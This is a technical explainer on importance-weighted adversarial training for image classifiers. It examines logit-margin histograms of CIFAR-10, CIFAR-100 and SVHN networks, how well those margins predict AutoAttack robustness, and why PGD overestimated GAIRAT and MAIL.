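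Wang and colleagues also warn that MAIL may be more sensitive than ordinary adversarial training to wrong labels.

EWAT uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes. Kanai and colleagues give its weighted loss as

(1 + w_n) ℓ_CE(z(x'_n), y_n), where w_n is proportional to −Σ_k p_k(x'_n) log p_k(x'_n)

and the w_n average one within each batch. The added 1 makes EWAT much gentler than GAIRAT. If the average entropy in a batch is 0.5, a prediction split 99% to 1% between two classes has a total weight of 1.11, and an even split has 2.39. Entropy does not use the label, however, so a confidently misclassified sample has as little extra weight as a confidently correct one.

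MART leaves cross-entropy on the PGD example unweighted and adds two terms:

−log p_y(x') − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x')) + λ KL(p(x) ‖ p(x')) (1 − p_y(x))

The second term penalises a high probability for the strongest wrong class. The third penalises a change in the output between the clean image and its attacked copy. It measures this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k), which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Only the third term depends on importance, through the factor 1 − p_y(x). This factor is 0.05 if the network gives the true class a probability of 0.95 on the clean image, and 0.7, fourteen times as large, if the probability is 0.3. Kanai and colleagues used λ = 6.

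### A separate perturbation size for each sample

MMA, the method of Ding and colleagues, tries to enlarge input margins directly. Let d(x, y) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify x. MMA sets out to minimise

Σ over correct samples of max(0, d_max − d(x, y)) + β Σ over misclassified samples of ℓ_CE(x, y)

The first sum rewards moving the boundary away from a correctly classified sample until the distance reaches d_max. The second is the ordinary training loss on the misclassified samples.

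The distance d depends on the network's weights in a complicated way, so its gradient is hard to compute. Ding and colleagues showed that lowering the loss at x + δ*, where δ* is the smallest successful perturbation, is enough to increase d. Suppose ℓ_LM at a distance t from an image is 50t − 1, so that it reaches zero at t = 0.02. If an update lowers the whole line by 0.5, ℓ_LM becomes 50t − 1.5, and the boundary moves out to t = 0.03.

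To approximate δ*, MMA runs PGD with an initial perturbation size and then searches along the resulting direction for the point where the soft logit margin loss is zero. It trains with cross-entropy at that point. In the version that Kanai and colleagues used, one third of the loss is cross-entropy on all the clean images, and two thirds is

Σ over correct samples with d < d_max of ℓ_CE(x + δ*, y) + Σ over misclassified samples of ℓ_CE(x, y)

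Ding and colleagues argue that a fixed perturbation size ε suits few samples. If ε is smaller than a sample's input margin, ordinary adversarial training increases a lower bound on that margin, and if ε is larger, it increases an upper bound. MMA instead sets each sample's perturbation size to its current input margin.

MMA is hard to assess with a histogram at a fixed ε. Kanai and colleagues set its d_max to 0.1255 (about 32/255), four times the usual radius, so MMA trained partly on perturbations far outside the ball on which they measured the margins. Ngnawé and colleagues also found that logit margins rank input margins poorly on two networks, one of which was trained with MMA.

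### The setup of the histogram experiment

Kanai and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10. For most methods, PGD took ten steps of 2/255 within a ball of radius 8/255, and training lasted 200 epochs, with the learning rate divided by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. They computed ℓ_LM for all 50,000 training images and plotted one histogram per method.

The histograms show margins at the last epoch and at the epoch with the best PGD accuracy. For a method such as GAIRAT, whose robustness PGD greatly overestimates, choosing the epoch by PGD accuracy may select one at which PGD is particularly weak.

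The training schedules differed. EWAT's learning rate dropped at epochs 100 and 105, because this gave better results than the usual schedule. By epoch 200 it had trained for 95 epochs at the lowest learning rate, compared with 50 for most of the other methods. MMA had its own schedule and PGD settings. These choices are reasonable if the goal is to get the best performance from each method, but the histograms then compare complete training recipes, so the differences between them don't come from the weights alone.

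Only the panel for standard training uses clean images, so a difference in shape between it and the panel for adversarial training could come from either the training or the attack. Adding histograms of the adversarially trained network's margins on clean images and the standard network's margins on PGD examples would separate these effects. If the adversarially trained network's margins had only one peak on clean images, the attack would be splitting the samples into groups.

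### Two peaks for adversarial training, one for the weighted methods

For ordinary adversarial training, Kanai and colleagues found two peaks in the histogram of ℓ_LM. The left peak contains samples they call easy, with clearly negative ℓ_LM, meaning that the true class has a much larger logit than any other class even after the attack. The right peak, near zero, contains samples they call difficult, which they regard as the important samples near the boundary.

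For GAIRAT, MAIL, MART and MMA, they report a single peak near zero, sharper than either peak of adversarial training. They conclude that these methods, by giving easy samples relatively small weights, reduce the margins of those samples without increasing the margins of difficult ones. This makes the network vulnerable around samples that ordinary adversarial training would have protected. They therefore propose a loss that acts more strongly on difficult samples without reducing the weight on easy ones.

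A simple model explains why weights might have this effect. Kanai and colleagues consider a single sample whose K logits all start at zero and which training can move directly. If its cross-entropy has weight w, its logit margin after a long training time t is approximately

log( Kwt + 1 − (K − 1) log(K − 1) )

For large t, doubling the weight adds only log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the margin. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.018 lowers the margin by about 4.

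Suppose that 70% of the samples are easy and stay correctly classified through all ten PGD steps, and that GAIRAT gives them a weight of 0.018 and the other 30%, the difficult samples, a weight of 1. Rescaling the weights to average one gives 0.058 and 3.2. In the model, the margins of the difficult samples are then larger by log 3.2 ≈ 1.2 than with equal weights, and those of the easy samples are smaller by about 2.9, so the average margin is lower by about 1.6. Any fixed, unequal weights that average one also lower the average margin, because the average of their logarithms is negative.

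In practice the weights change during training, which probably compresses the histogram further. An easy sample has a small weight, so its margin can shrink as the network adjusts to other samples. Once PGD can change the sample's predicted class, its weight rises again. Samples would then tend to collect where the weight function changes from low to high.

We can estimate the logit margin above which MAIL gives samples little weight. When only two classes have appreciable probability, a logit margin of m corresponds to a probability margin (PM) of tanh(m/2), so PM = β = 0.5 corresponds to m = log 3 ≈ 1.1. With this β, a sample with a logit margin of 4 has a weight below 0.01. MAIL therefore does little to push margins much above 1, and we would expect a peak near zero from its formula.

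The model does not explain why the difficult samples failed to make even the small gain it predicts. In a real network, all samples share the same parameters, and the attack adapts to every update. A difficult sample may also have a wrong label or lie very close to an image of another class, and giving the sample a larger weight does not solve either problem.

The histograms also only count how many images fall in each bin, so they cannot establish that easy samples lost margin while difficult ones gained nothing. Two networks could have the same histogram with different images in each peak. One could test the claim by grouping the images by their peak under ordinary adversarial training, then plotting the GAIRAT margins of each group separately. The test would also need a comparison of two ordinary adversarial training runs with different random seeds, to find out how many images change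 peaks by chance.

### SVHN and TRADES

The two peaks do not appear in every setting. On SVHN they had merged into one by epoch 200, and the samples that formed the right peak at epoch 100 may simply have been slower to learn. If so, "difficult" describes a stage of training as much as a property of the images, and longer training or a larger network might also merge the peaks on CIFAR-10. (The histograms for CIFAR-100 and for a larger network on CIFAR-10 show similar tendencies to the main ones, according to Kanai and colleagues.)

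Memorisation is another possible explanation. Late in training, the network may fit the PGD examples of its training images without becoming more robust on new ones. Histograms of the margins on test images at both epochs would help distinguish the two explanations. If the peaks merge on training images but not on test images, memorisation is the more likely cause.

TRADES, a widely used alternative to ordinary adversarial training, raises a different problem. It gives every sample the same weight and minimises the average of

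ℓ_CE(z(x), y) + β KL(p(x) ‖ p(x'))

where the attack chooses x' to maximise the KL term, not cross-entropy. (Wang and colleagues write the divergence with p(x) and p(x') in the opposite order.) The first term makes the network accurate on clean images, and the second keeps its output stable under attack. Kanai and colleagues used β = 6.

On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network, TRADES produced two peaks close together. Kanai and colleagues suggest this might be because the attack and the training minimise different objectives. The form of the loss may also contribute, because the KL term is zero whenever the outputs on x and x' are identical, even if the true class barely leads on both. Only the cross-entropy on clean images directly rewards a larger margin.

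TRADES therefore shows that the two groups can move closer together without importance weights. Close peaks also don't imply poor robustness, because TRADES was slightly more robust than ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack on this network. A compressed histogram is a reason to examine a method more closely, but by itself it doesn't show what caused the compression or how the compression affects robustness.

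### Why probability margins hide the peaks

Kanai and colleagues also plotted histograms of the probability margin, where the two groups were much harder to see. Most correctly classified samples fell into one large group at the confident end, with a tail resembling an exponential distribution.

The softmax compresses large logit margins. In the two-class approximation, logit margins of 1, 4 and 8 become probability margins of 0.46, 0.964 and 0.999. A histogram with bins of width 0.05 puts the last two in the same bin. If the logit margins had one peak at 4 and another at 8, the histogram of probability margins would show only one peak.

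The two margins can also rank samples differently. Suppose a ten-class network gives the true class a logit of 1 and every wrong class a logit of 0. The logit margin is 1 and the probability margin is 0.15. On another sample, the true class has a logit of 0.5, one wrong class has 0 and the other eight have −10. The logit margin is smaller, at 0.5, but the probability margin is larger, at 0.24. Kanai and colleagues write that the probability margin could also divide samples into easy and difficult ones, since softmax preserves the order of the logits. But softmax preserves that order within each sample, and it can still change the order of the margins between samples.

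### What the mean margins add

Kanai and colleagues also report the mean ℓ_LM on the PGD examples of the training set at the last epoch. More negative values mean larger margins in favour of the true class.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | −3.66 | −6.96 | −2.41 | −7.55 |
| MART | −3.46 | −5.65 | −1.76 | −8.08 |
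| EWAT | −2.25 | −5.69 | −1.36 | −9.32 |
| GAIRAT | −0.26 | −0.72 | −0.68 | −3.91 |
| MAIL | −0.03 | −0.20 | +0.68 | −1.17 |
| MMA | +0.56 | −2.73 | +2.07 | −4.31 |

GAIRAT and MAIL have much smaller average margins than ordinary adversarial training in all four settings, which agrees with the histograms. The differences are far larger than the reported variation, which is at most 0.1 for these two methods.

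The summary "importance-aware methods reduce margins" is fair for GAIRAT and MAIL, but not for all five methods. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, MART's mean margin is almost the same as that of ordinary adversarial training. MART's histogram also has a sharp peak near zero, so it must have a long tail of samples with very large margins. On SVHN, EWAT has a clearly larger mean margin than ordinary adversarial training. MART's is also larger there, but with a variation of ±2 the difference is not meaningful.

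The mean also depends on the network. For ordinary adversarial training, it changed from −3.66 on PreActResNet-18 to −6.96 on WideResNet-34-10, a difference almost as large as the one between ordinary adversarial training and GAIRAT on PreActResNet-18. For MMA, the mean changed sign. A mean from one paper is therefore of little use as a reference value for a different network in another paper.

Kanai and colleagues caution that the distributions have long tails. The mean can therefore be a value that hardly any sample has. For example, if half the samples are at −7 and half at −0.3, the mean is −3.65, close to the actual value for ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but no sample is near it. If training later moved the first half to −12 and left the second half unchanged, the mean would fall to −6.15. The whole training set would appear safer, even though the samples near the boundary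 would be as fragile as before.

A long positive tail can cause the opposite error, making the mean positive even when the network classifies most samples correctly. For example, if 80% of samples are at −1, and so correctly classified, and 20% are at +7, the mean is +0.6. MMA's mean of +0.56 therefore does not imply that most of its training samples are misclassified under attack.

### How to make the comparison fair

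The following procedure avoids most of these problems:

1. Use the same images for every method, and keep each image's index so that its margins can be compared across networks. Plot training and test images separately.
2. Measure every network, including the one with standard training, on both clean and attacked images.
3. Use the same ε and the same set of attacks for every network, and do not rely on PGD with cross-entropy alone.
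4. Choose checkpoints a fixed number of epochs after the last reduction in the learning rate, and plot several other epochs as well.
5. Use the same bins and the same axis for every histogram, and plot shares instead of counts when datasets differ in size. (SVHN has 73,257 training images, CIFAR-10 has 50,000.)
6. Report several quantiles, for example the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, and the share of images with ℓ_LM above zero.
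7. Repeat the training with several random seeds.
8. Plot the margins again after dividing them by a measure of each network's scale.

The share of margins above zero is the error rate under the chosen attack, and rescaling the logits does not change it. Rescaling also preserves the sign of the mean, so a difference in scale cannot explain why the mean on CIFAR-10 is negative for ordinary adversarial training and positive for MMA. The quantiles, the width of a peak and the apparent number of peaks depend on scale. If a network has peaks at −8 and −1, dividing all its logits by 20 moves the peaks to −0.4 and −0.05. With bins of width 0.5, they appear as one sharp peak near zero, although no prediction has changed.

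### Dividing margins by a measure of scale

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) give an early example of this last step in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. They wanted to explain why some networks generalise better than others that fit their training data equally well. Their bound on the error depends on the margins divided by the network's spectral complexity, which is the product of the layers' spectral norms multiplied by a correction factor. The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an L2 distance, so the product of these norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant when the nonlinear units between layers do not stretch distances.

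A large network can fit random labels, but only by memorising them. After normalisation, a network trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels had clearly smaller margins than the same type of network trained with the true labels, as one would expect on a harder task.

Their measure is not ideal for histograms of adversarial robustness. It was designed to study generalisation on clean data and uses the L2 norm, whereas the attacks here use L∞. The product of spectral norms over many layers can also greatly overestimate how steep the network is. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs to a standard range, so multiplying the layer's weights by a constant can change this product without changing the network's predictions. The calculation therefore has to include the rescaling.

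A more direct choice for a given ε is the gradient-based sum from the test for potentially misclassified samples, max_k ‖∇z_k(x)‖_1 + ‖∇z_y(x)‖_1. Its median over the clean images gives one number per network. Suppose one network has a median logit margin of 3.5 and a median gradient sum of 100, and another has 0.9 and 20. The first has the larger margin, but dividing each margin by its gradient sum gives 0.035 for the first and 0.045 for the second, or about 9/255 and 11/255. These are only rough estimates of distance, since the logits can change more steeply nearby than at the clean images themselves.

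Dividing the margins by their standard deviation or their median would also cancel the scale of the logits, but neither statistic measures how quickly the logits change with the input. Dividing by the median would also give every network with a positive median margin a median of 1, which removes one of the differences the comparison is meant to detect.

Dividing by the gradients would probably strengthen the original conclusion about the importance-aware methods. Kanai and colleagues found that the largest logit gradients of these methods tended to be larger than those of ordinary adversarial training, while EWAT's were about the same. The logits of GAIRAT and MAIL are therefore not just scaled-down versions of those from ordinary adversarial training, because scaling down all the logits would have shrunk their gradients too.

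## Whether the histograms agree with attacks

If small margins indicate weak local robustness, GAIRAT, MAIL and MMA should do worse under a strong attack than ordinary adversarial training, which gives many training points large margins. Kanai and colleagues attacked the same kinds of network on test images at ε = 8/255, with three training runs per method, and these three methods did much worse. The margins were far less reliable for predicting smaller differences between methods.

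Earlier papers had already reported that GAIRAT, MART and MMA were weaker than ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack or similar attacks, so the comparison is not a blind prediction.

### Robust accuracy of the six methods

The table gives accuracies in percent for CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18. PGD uses 100 steps. The next column shows the same attack with cross-entropy replaced by the Carlini–Wagner loss, which is ℓ_LM or a close variant of it. SPSA estimates gradients from the network's outputs at random nearby points, using 256 points for each of 100 steps.

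| Training method | Clean | PGD | PGD, Carlini–Wagner loss | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 81.6 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| EWAT | 82.8 | 52.3 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.2 |
| MART | 78.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 54.2 | 46.9 |
| MAIL | 79.5 | 55.0 | 42.1 | 49.1 | 39.6 |
| GAIRAT | 78.7 | 62.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 | 37.7 |
| MMA | 85.5 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 56.3 | 37.2 |

GAIRAT is the most robust of the six methods under PGD, by seven points, but only fifth under AutoAttack. Its mean ℓ_LM on attacked training images is −0.26, compared with −3.66 for ordinary adversarial training, so the margins showed a weakness that PGD accuracy did not.

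Kanai and colleagues used PGD to find the points at which they measured the margins. The share of those points with a positive ℓ_LM is therefore the error rate under PGD, and it misses the same vulnerable images that PGD accuracy misses. The histogram also shows how far the other points are from zero. If an image is still correctly classified after PGD, but by a margin of only 0.3, a slightly better attack may get it misclassified, whereas an image with a margin of 8 would probably withstand that attack.

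Other groups have found the same pattern. Wang and colleagues reported that GAIRAT did well under PGD but poorly under AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) found that GAIRAT and MAIL improved on ordinary adversarial training under PGD but did much worse under stronger attacks. It suggests that this happens because these methods greatly reduce the influence of less vulnerable examples, which is close to the cause that Kanai and colleagues inferred from the histograms.

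The result for MAIL applies to the version built on ordinary adversarial training. Wang and colleagues also combined MAIL with TRADES and recommend the combination as the default because of its results under AutoAttack. So weighting by margin does not necessarily make a network weak under AutoAttack.

The baseline also looks sound. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trained the same architecture against ten-step PGD and measured 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 23.78% on CIFAR-100, close to the 48.0% and 23.7% from Kanai and colleagues.

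### Ranking the methods by their mean margins

Kanai and colleagues do not report a rank correlation between margins and robust accuracy, but one can calculate it from their tables. Spearman's ρ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For six methods it is

ρ = 1 − (Σ d²) / 35

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, the order by mean margin, largest first, is ordinary adversarial training, MART, EWAT, GAIRAT, MAIL, MMA. The order by AutoAttack accuracy is EWAT, ordinary adversarial training, MART, MAIL, GAIRAT, MMA. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 8/35 ≈ 0.77.

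The next table gives the AutoAttack accuracies in all four settings (AT is ordinary adversarial training). The last two columns show how well the rankings by mean margin and by PGD accuracy each agree with AutoAttack's ranking.

| Setting | AT | EWAT | MART | MAIL | GAIRAT | MMA | ρ, mean margin | ρ, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 46.9 | 39.6 | 37.7 | 37.2 | 0.77 | −0.14 |
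| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 51.9 | 51.6 | 50.4 | 43.3 | 41.8 | 43.1 | 0.83 | −0.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.7 | 23.5 | 23.9 | 16.7 | 19.8 | 18.4 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| SVHN | 45.6 | 47.6 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 37.6 | 41.0 | 0.83 | −0.77 |

In three of the four settings, ranking the methods by PGD accuracy is misleading, while ranking them by mean margin works fairly well. On CIFAR-100, PGD accuracy does slightly better than mean margin.

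The correlations for the mean margin come almost entirely from a split between two groups of three methods. In every setting, ordinary adversarial training, EWAT and MART have the largest mean margins and are the most robust under AutoAttack. The weakest of these beats the best of the other three by between 3.7 points, on CIFAR-100, and 7.3 points, on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network. A ranking that separated the two groups perfectly but ordered the methods within each group at random would still give an average ρ of 0.77.

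Within each group, ranking methods by margin does little better than chance. The three methods in a group form three pairs in each of the four settings, or 12 pairs in total. The margins give the right order for 9 of the 12 pairs in the strong group and 6 of 12 in the weak group, while guessing would get 6 right on average. Some of these pairs have no clear order. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, for example, EWAT leads ordinary adversarial training by only 0.2 points, and its results vary by ±0.7 between runs.

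The comparison also covers only six methods, so a random ranking would reach a ρ of 0.77 or more about 5% of the time. The four settings involve the same methods, so they are not independent tests.

Kanai and colleagues computed the mean margins on training images after the last epoch, but they measured robust accuracy on test images, using weights from the epoch with the best PGD accuracy. These differences make the match between the two groupings more impressive, but they also make any single disagreement hard to interpret. Mean margins on test images at the same checkpoint would be a cleaner comparison.

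A smaller mean margin need not make a network less robust. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, EWAT has a mean margin of 2.25, nearly 40% below the 3.66 of ordinary adversarial training, but the two have almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack. One possible reason is that EWAT mostly reduced margins that were larger than necessary. If a margin of 2 is enough to withstand every attack within ε, reducing a sample's margin from 8 to 5 does not make the network less robust, but it lowers the mean as much as reducing another sample's margin from 3 to 0.

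### Other networks, datasets and radii

Mean margins are unreliable for comparing the robustness of different architectures. Under ordinary adversarial training, replacing PreActResNet-18 with WideResNet-34-10 raises the mean margin on CIFAR-10 from 3.66 to 6.96, but robust accuracy rises only from 48.0% to 51.9%. A larger network can fit its training images much better and produce larger logits without a matching gain on test images.

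Ranking networks of different sizes by mean margin can also put them in the wrong order. MMA on WideResNet-34-10 has a larger mean margin than EWAT on PreActResNet-18, 2.73 against 2.25, yet its robust accuracy is five points lower. Comparing networks across datasets has the same problem. GAIRAT's mean margin on SVHN, 3.91, exceeds that of ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture, but its robust accuracy is lower, 37.6% against 48.0%.

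The split between the two groups can also depend on the radius. Kanai and colleagues repeated AutoAttack at larger radii without retraining the networks. On CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, the split persisted. At 16/255, the strong group kept 13% to 15% accuracy and the weak group about 8% to 9%. But on SVHN at the same radius, MMA had the highest accuracy of the six, about 14%, compared with 10.6% for ordinary adversarial training.

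This reversal may occur because MMA trains with perturbations of up to about 32/255 on some samples, while the other methods train within 8/255. A margin measured after an attack at 8/255 doesn't show how quickly it would shrink under a larger attack, so two networks with the same margin at 8/255 can lose it at very different radii.

### Why PGD overestimated GAIRAT and MAIL

Kanai and colleagues measured gradients to explain how networks with such small margins could withstand PGD. GAIRAT had the smallest gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image, and MAIL the second smallest. Yet the importance-aware methods tended to have steeper logits than ordinary adversarial training.

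A formula shows how the loss can be nearly flat while the logits are steep. The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum over the wrong classes:

∇ℓ_CE = Σ_(k≠y) p_k (∇z_k − ∇z_y)

If the softmax spreads its probability over many classes, several wrong classes have similar weights. Their gradients can point in different directions and partly cancel, even when each one is large. Small logit margins make this spread more likely.

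A small gradient cannot be the whole explanation, however, because PGD with the L∞ norm uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Unless the gradient rounds to zero, its direction must also be poor.

For example, suppose an image has two pixel values and there are three classes. The true class has a constant logit of 0.3. The wrong classes have logits of 0.05 and 0, with gradients (10, 8) and (−2, −10). ε is 8/255.

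1. The probabilities of the wrong classes are about 0.31 and 0.29, so the gradient of cross-entropy is about (2.5, −0.5).
2. Starting from the image itself, PGD therefore raises the first pixel value and lowers the second. At the corner of the ball, the wrong logits are 0.11 and 0.25, so the prediction is still correct. The gradient has the same signs there, and PGD stays at that corner.
3. Raising both pixel values would have brought the first wrong logit to 0.61 and flipped the label.
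4. If the attacker multiplies all logits by 10 before applying softmax, the probabilities of the wrong classes become about 0.07 and 0.04. The strongest wrong class now dominates the sum, both entries of the gradient are positive, and PGD finds the error.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) tried this change on GAIRAT in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. Multiplying the logits by 10 during the attack lowered GAIRAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by roughly ten points, to about 44%. The same change weakened the attack against ordinary adversarial training, where the attack was already strongest with unscaled logits. They noted that running PGD for 200 small steps barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy, so adding steps does not reliably reveal the problem. Kanai and colleagues later found that GAIRAT and MAIL both tended to lose accuracy as the multiplier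 grew, though AutoAttack remained the stronger test.

The model by Atzmon and colleagues had the opposite problem, with logits so large that dividing them helped the attacker. An evaluation that scales logits should therefore try multipliers both above and below one.

The results for SPSA also suggest that GAIRAT's gradients mislead PGD. SPSA is weaker than PGD against ordinary adversarial training, leaving 56.8% accuracy where PGD leaves 52.5%, but much stronger against GAIRAT, leaving 47.4% where PGD leaves 62.0%. SPSA only estimates gradients, so it should not normally beat PGD, which uses exact ones, by this much. Kanai and colleagues conclude that the importance-aware methods hide useful gradients instead of removing adversarial examples.

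Switching PGD to the Carlini–Wagner loss exposes most of the weakness. PGD with this loss ranks the five methods other than MMA in the same order as AutoAttack in three of the four settings. In the fourth, on CIFAR-100, it swaps only ordinary adversarial training and MART, which differ by 0.2 points under either attack. For these five methods, this attack is a better screening test than the mean margin on training images.

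It fails badly on MMA, leaving 51.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18 where AutoAttack leaves 37.2%. MMA has the highest mean ℓ_LM of the six in that setting, +0.56, so here the margins indicated a problem that neither form of PGD revealed. On SVHN the gap between the two attacks is even larger, 59.1% against 41.0%.

Kanai and colleagues attribute MMA's weakness to its gradients, which are the largest of all the methods. Large gradients don't fully explain this gap, because ordinary PGD uses the same gradients and misses most of the errors. Unlike PGD, AutoAttack adapts its step size and targets one wrong class at a time, and either difference could matter. Kanai and colleagues also found that the gradient toward the wrong class with the largest logit was smaller than the gradient toward a randomly chosen wrong class. The wrong class with the largest logit may therefore not be the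 easiest to reach, and an attack that tries several classes has an advantage.

### Steepness and entropy as explanations

The estimated rate of potentially misclassified samples is based on comparing each image's margin with the logit gradients at that image, so it accounts for how steeply the logits change and does not depend on their scale.

Kanai and colleagues calculated the rate on both training and test images. Most importance-aware methods had a higher rate than ordinary adversarial training, but EWAT's was not consistently higher. Methods with a high rate on test images had low accuracy under AutoAttack. They call the rate a reasonable metric for estimating robustness, but they plot it without giving the values, so readers can't calculate whether it ranks the methods better than the mean margin does.

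The test-set rate is more relevant because it uses the same kind of images as the attack. The rate makes a network look safer than it is if the logits are flat at the data points but steep nearby. Kanai and colleagues measured large logit gradients for GAIRAT, which suggest that its logits are not flat in this way, even though its cross-entropy is.

Kim, Tack and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy Weighted Adversarial Training*, instead attribute the vulnerability of GAIRAT and MART to the high entropy of the networks' outputs. Their method, EWAT, therefore gives more weight to uncertain examples. Kanai and colleagues argue that the logit margin is more closely connected to robustness, since an attack succeeds exactly when it reverses the margin.

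The two explanations overlap because shrinking all the logits lowers every positive margin and also raises the entropy, but they can disagree about individual samples. Suppose a ten-class network gives the true class and one wrong class equal logits, with the other eight far below. The margin is zero and the entropy is about log 2, or 0.69. On another image, the true class has a logit of 1 and the nine wrong classes have logits of 0, so the margin is 1 and the entropy is about 2.23. Ranking by entropy alone would make the first image look safer, even though its top two classes are tied.

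If high entropy makes MART vulnerable, as the entropy explanation holds, the effect must be small, because MART is only 1.1 points below ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, and slightly above it on SVHN and CIFAR-100. But the margin explanation is hard to reconcile with EWAT, which has a much smaller mean margin on CIFAR-10 and no loss of robustness. Comparing method averages cannot show which explanation is right. That would require recording the margin and entropy of each test image for a single network, and checking which better predicts whether AutoAttack flips the label.

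### When a lower loss means more errors

Mean margins and robust accuracy can disagree even when an attack finds the exact worst case, as Le and colleagues proved in work first posted in 2025. For the logit margin loss, cross-entropy and DLR, and at any positive attack budget, there are two classifiers and data for which the one with the lower worst-case loss is wrong almost everywhere while the other is always right.

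Cross-entropy can be lower for a wrong prediction than for a correct one. With ten classes, a wrong prediction can have a loss just above log 2 ≈ 0.69 and a correct one a loss just below log 10 ≈ 2.30, so a classifier that is wrong on every image can have less than a third of the loss of one that is always right.

The logit margin loss distinguishes correct from incorrect classifications on each image, so a disagreement can arise only when the losses are averaged over images, as in the earlier example of ten images where the network with the lower average loss was robust on only one.

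These are extreme constructions, and the theorem doesn't establish how often trained networks behave this way. Le and colleagues looked for disagreements on CIFAR-10 by comparing a published ResNet-18 with eight other models. They attacked the test set and calculated worst-case accuracy and cross-entropy over the same candidate inputs. One of the eight models had higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 under all three kinds of attack budget. They also found clean images that one network misclassified with a lower cross-entropy than another network that classified them correctly, but they selected these images to demonstrate the effect.

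The experiment used cross-entropy, so it does not measure how often the mean logit margin ranks networks wrongly. The correlations of 0.77 to 0.89 suggest that the mean is informative when methods differ greatly. By the theorem, this agreement depends on the networks and the data, so it has to be checked again for new methods.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual reference test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as "widely considered as the most reliable evaluation benchmark". But researchers do not always run it the same way. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out the FAB attack and tests a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images, which gives accuracies about half a point higher than the official leaderboard. That is more than the gap between EWAT and ordinary adversarial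 training in any of the comparisons on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench for ε = 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It is a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June, still lists it first. The best accuracy among the six methods that Kanai and colleagues compared was 51.9%, so their results may not apply to networks this large trained on this much data.

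The second entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the same network after training. It scores higher under the standard AutoAttack, at 75.28%, the figure Bunzel gives for the most robust model. But RobustBench lists its best known robust accuracy as 73.10%, because an attack adapted to the added operation finds more errors. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a similar drop for MeanSparse, from 44.78% to 42.25%, while the top entry has 42.67% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack can therefore overestimate robustness by a few points, and in both cases the adapted attack reverses the order of the top two networks.

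## What happens when training raises the margins

The comparison of existing methods shows only that small margins and weakness under AutoAttack tend to occur together. If small margins cause the weakness, training that raises them should make a network more robust. Kanai and colleagues tested this with a new loss for the samples with the smallest margins. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on the dataset and network, but the largest gain came on a dataset where the mean margin hardly changed.

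### Why not train on the logit margin loss itself

Kanai and colleagues decided against raising logit margins by minimising ℓ_LM directly, partly because ℓ_LM depends only on the logit of the true class and the highest logit among the wrong classes. The class with the third-highest logit may have a steeper logit and be easier for an attacker to reach, but minimising ℓ_LM does not directly lower that logit.

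They also object that ℓ_LM is not infinite-sample consistent. A loss has this property if minimising it with unlimited data produces a classifier that predicts the most probable class for every input. Suppose that 40% of many identical images have the label cat, 30% dog and 30% truck, so the best prediction is cat. If the network gives cat a logit of a ≥ 0 and the other two classes a logit of 0, the average ℓ_LM is

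0.4 × (−a) + 0.6 × a = 0.2a

This average is lowest at a = 0, and no other choice of logits gives a lower one, so minimising ℓ_LM would leave all three classes tied. If 70% of the labels are cat, the average is −0.4a, which falls without limit as a grows, so minimising it would keep increasing the network's logits.

### The one-vs-the-rest loss and the switching rule

Kanai and colleagues use the one-vs-the-rest loss, or OVR, which involves every logit and is infinite-sample consistent:

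ℓ_OVR(x, y) = log(1 + e^(−z_y)) + Σ_(k≠y) log(1 + e^(z_k))

The OVR loss treats the K logits as K separate yes-or-no classifiers. It is small when the true class has a large positive logit and every wrong class has a large negative one. For the cat images with 40% agreement, the best logits under OVR are log(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41 for cat and log(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85 for each of the other two classes, so the network predicts cat.

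Unlike cross-entropy, OVR compares each logit with zero rather than with the other logits. The logits 2.0, 1.2 and −0.5, with the true class first, have an OVR loss of 2.06 and a cross-entropy of 0.43. Subtracting 1 from all three lowers the OVR loss to 1.31 but changes neither cross-entropy nor ℓ_LM.

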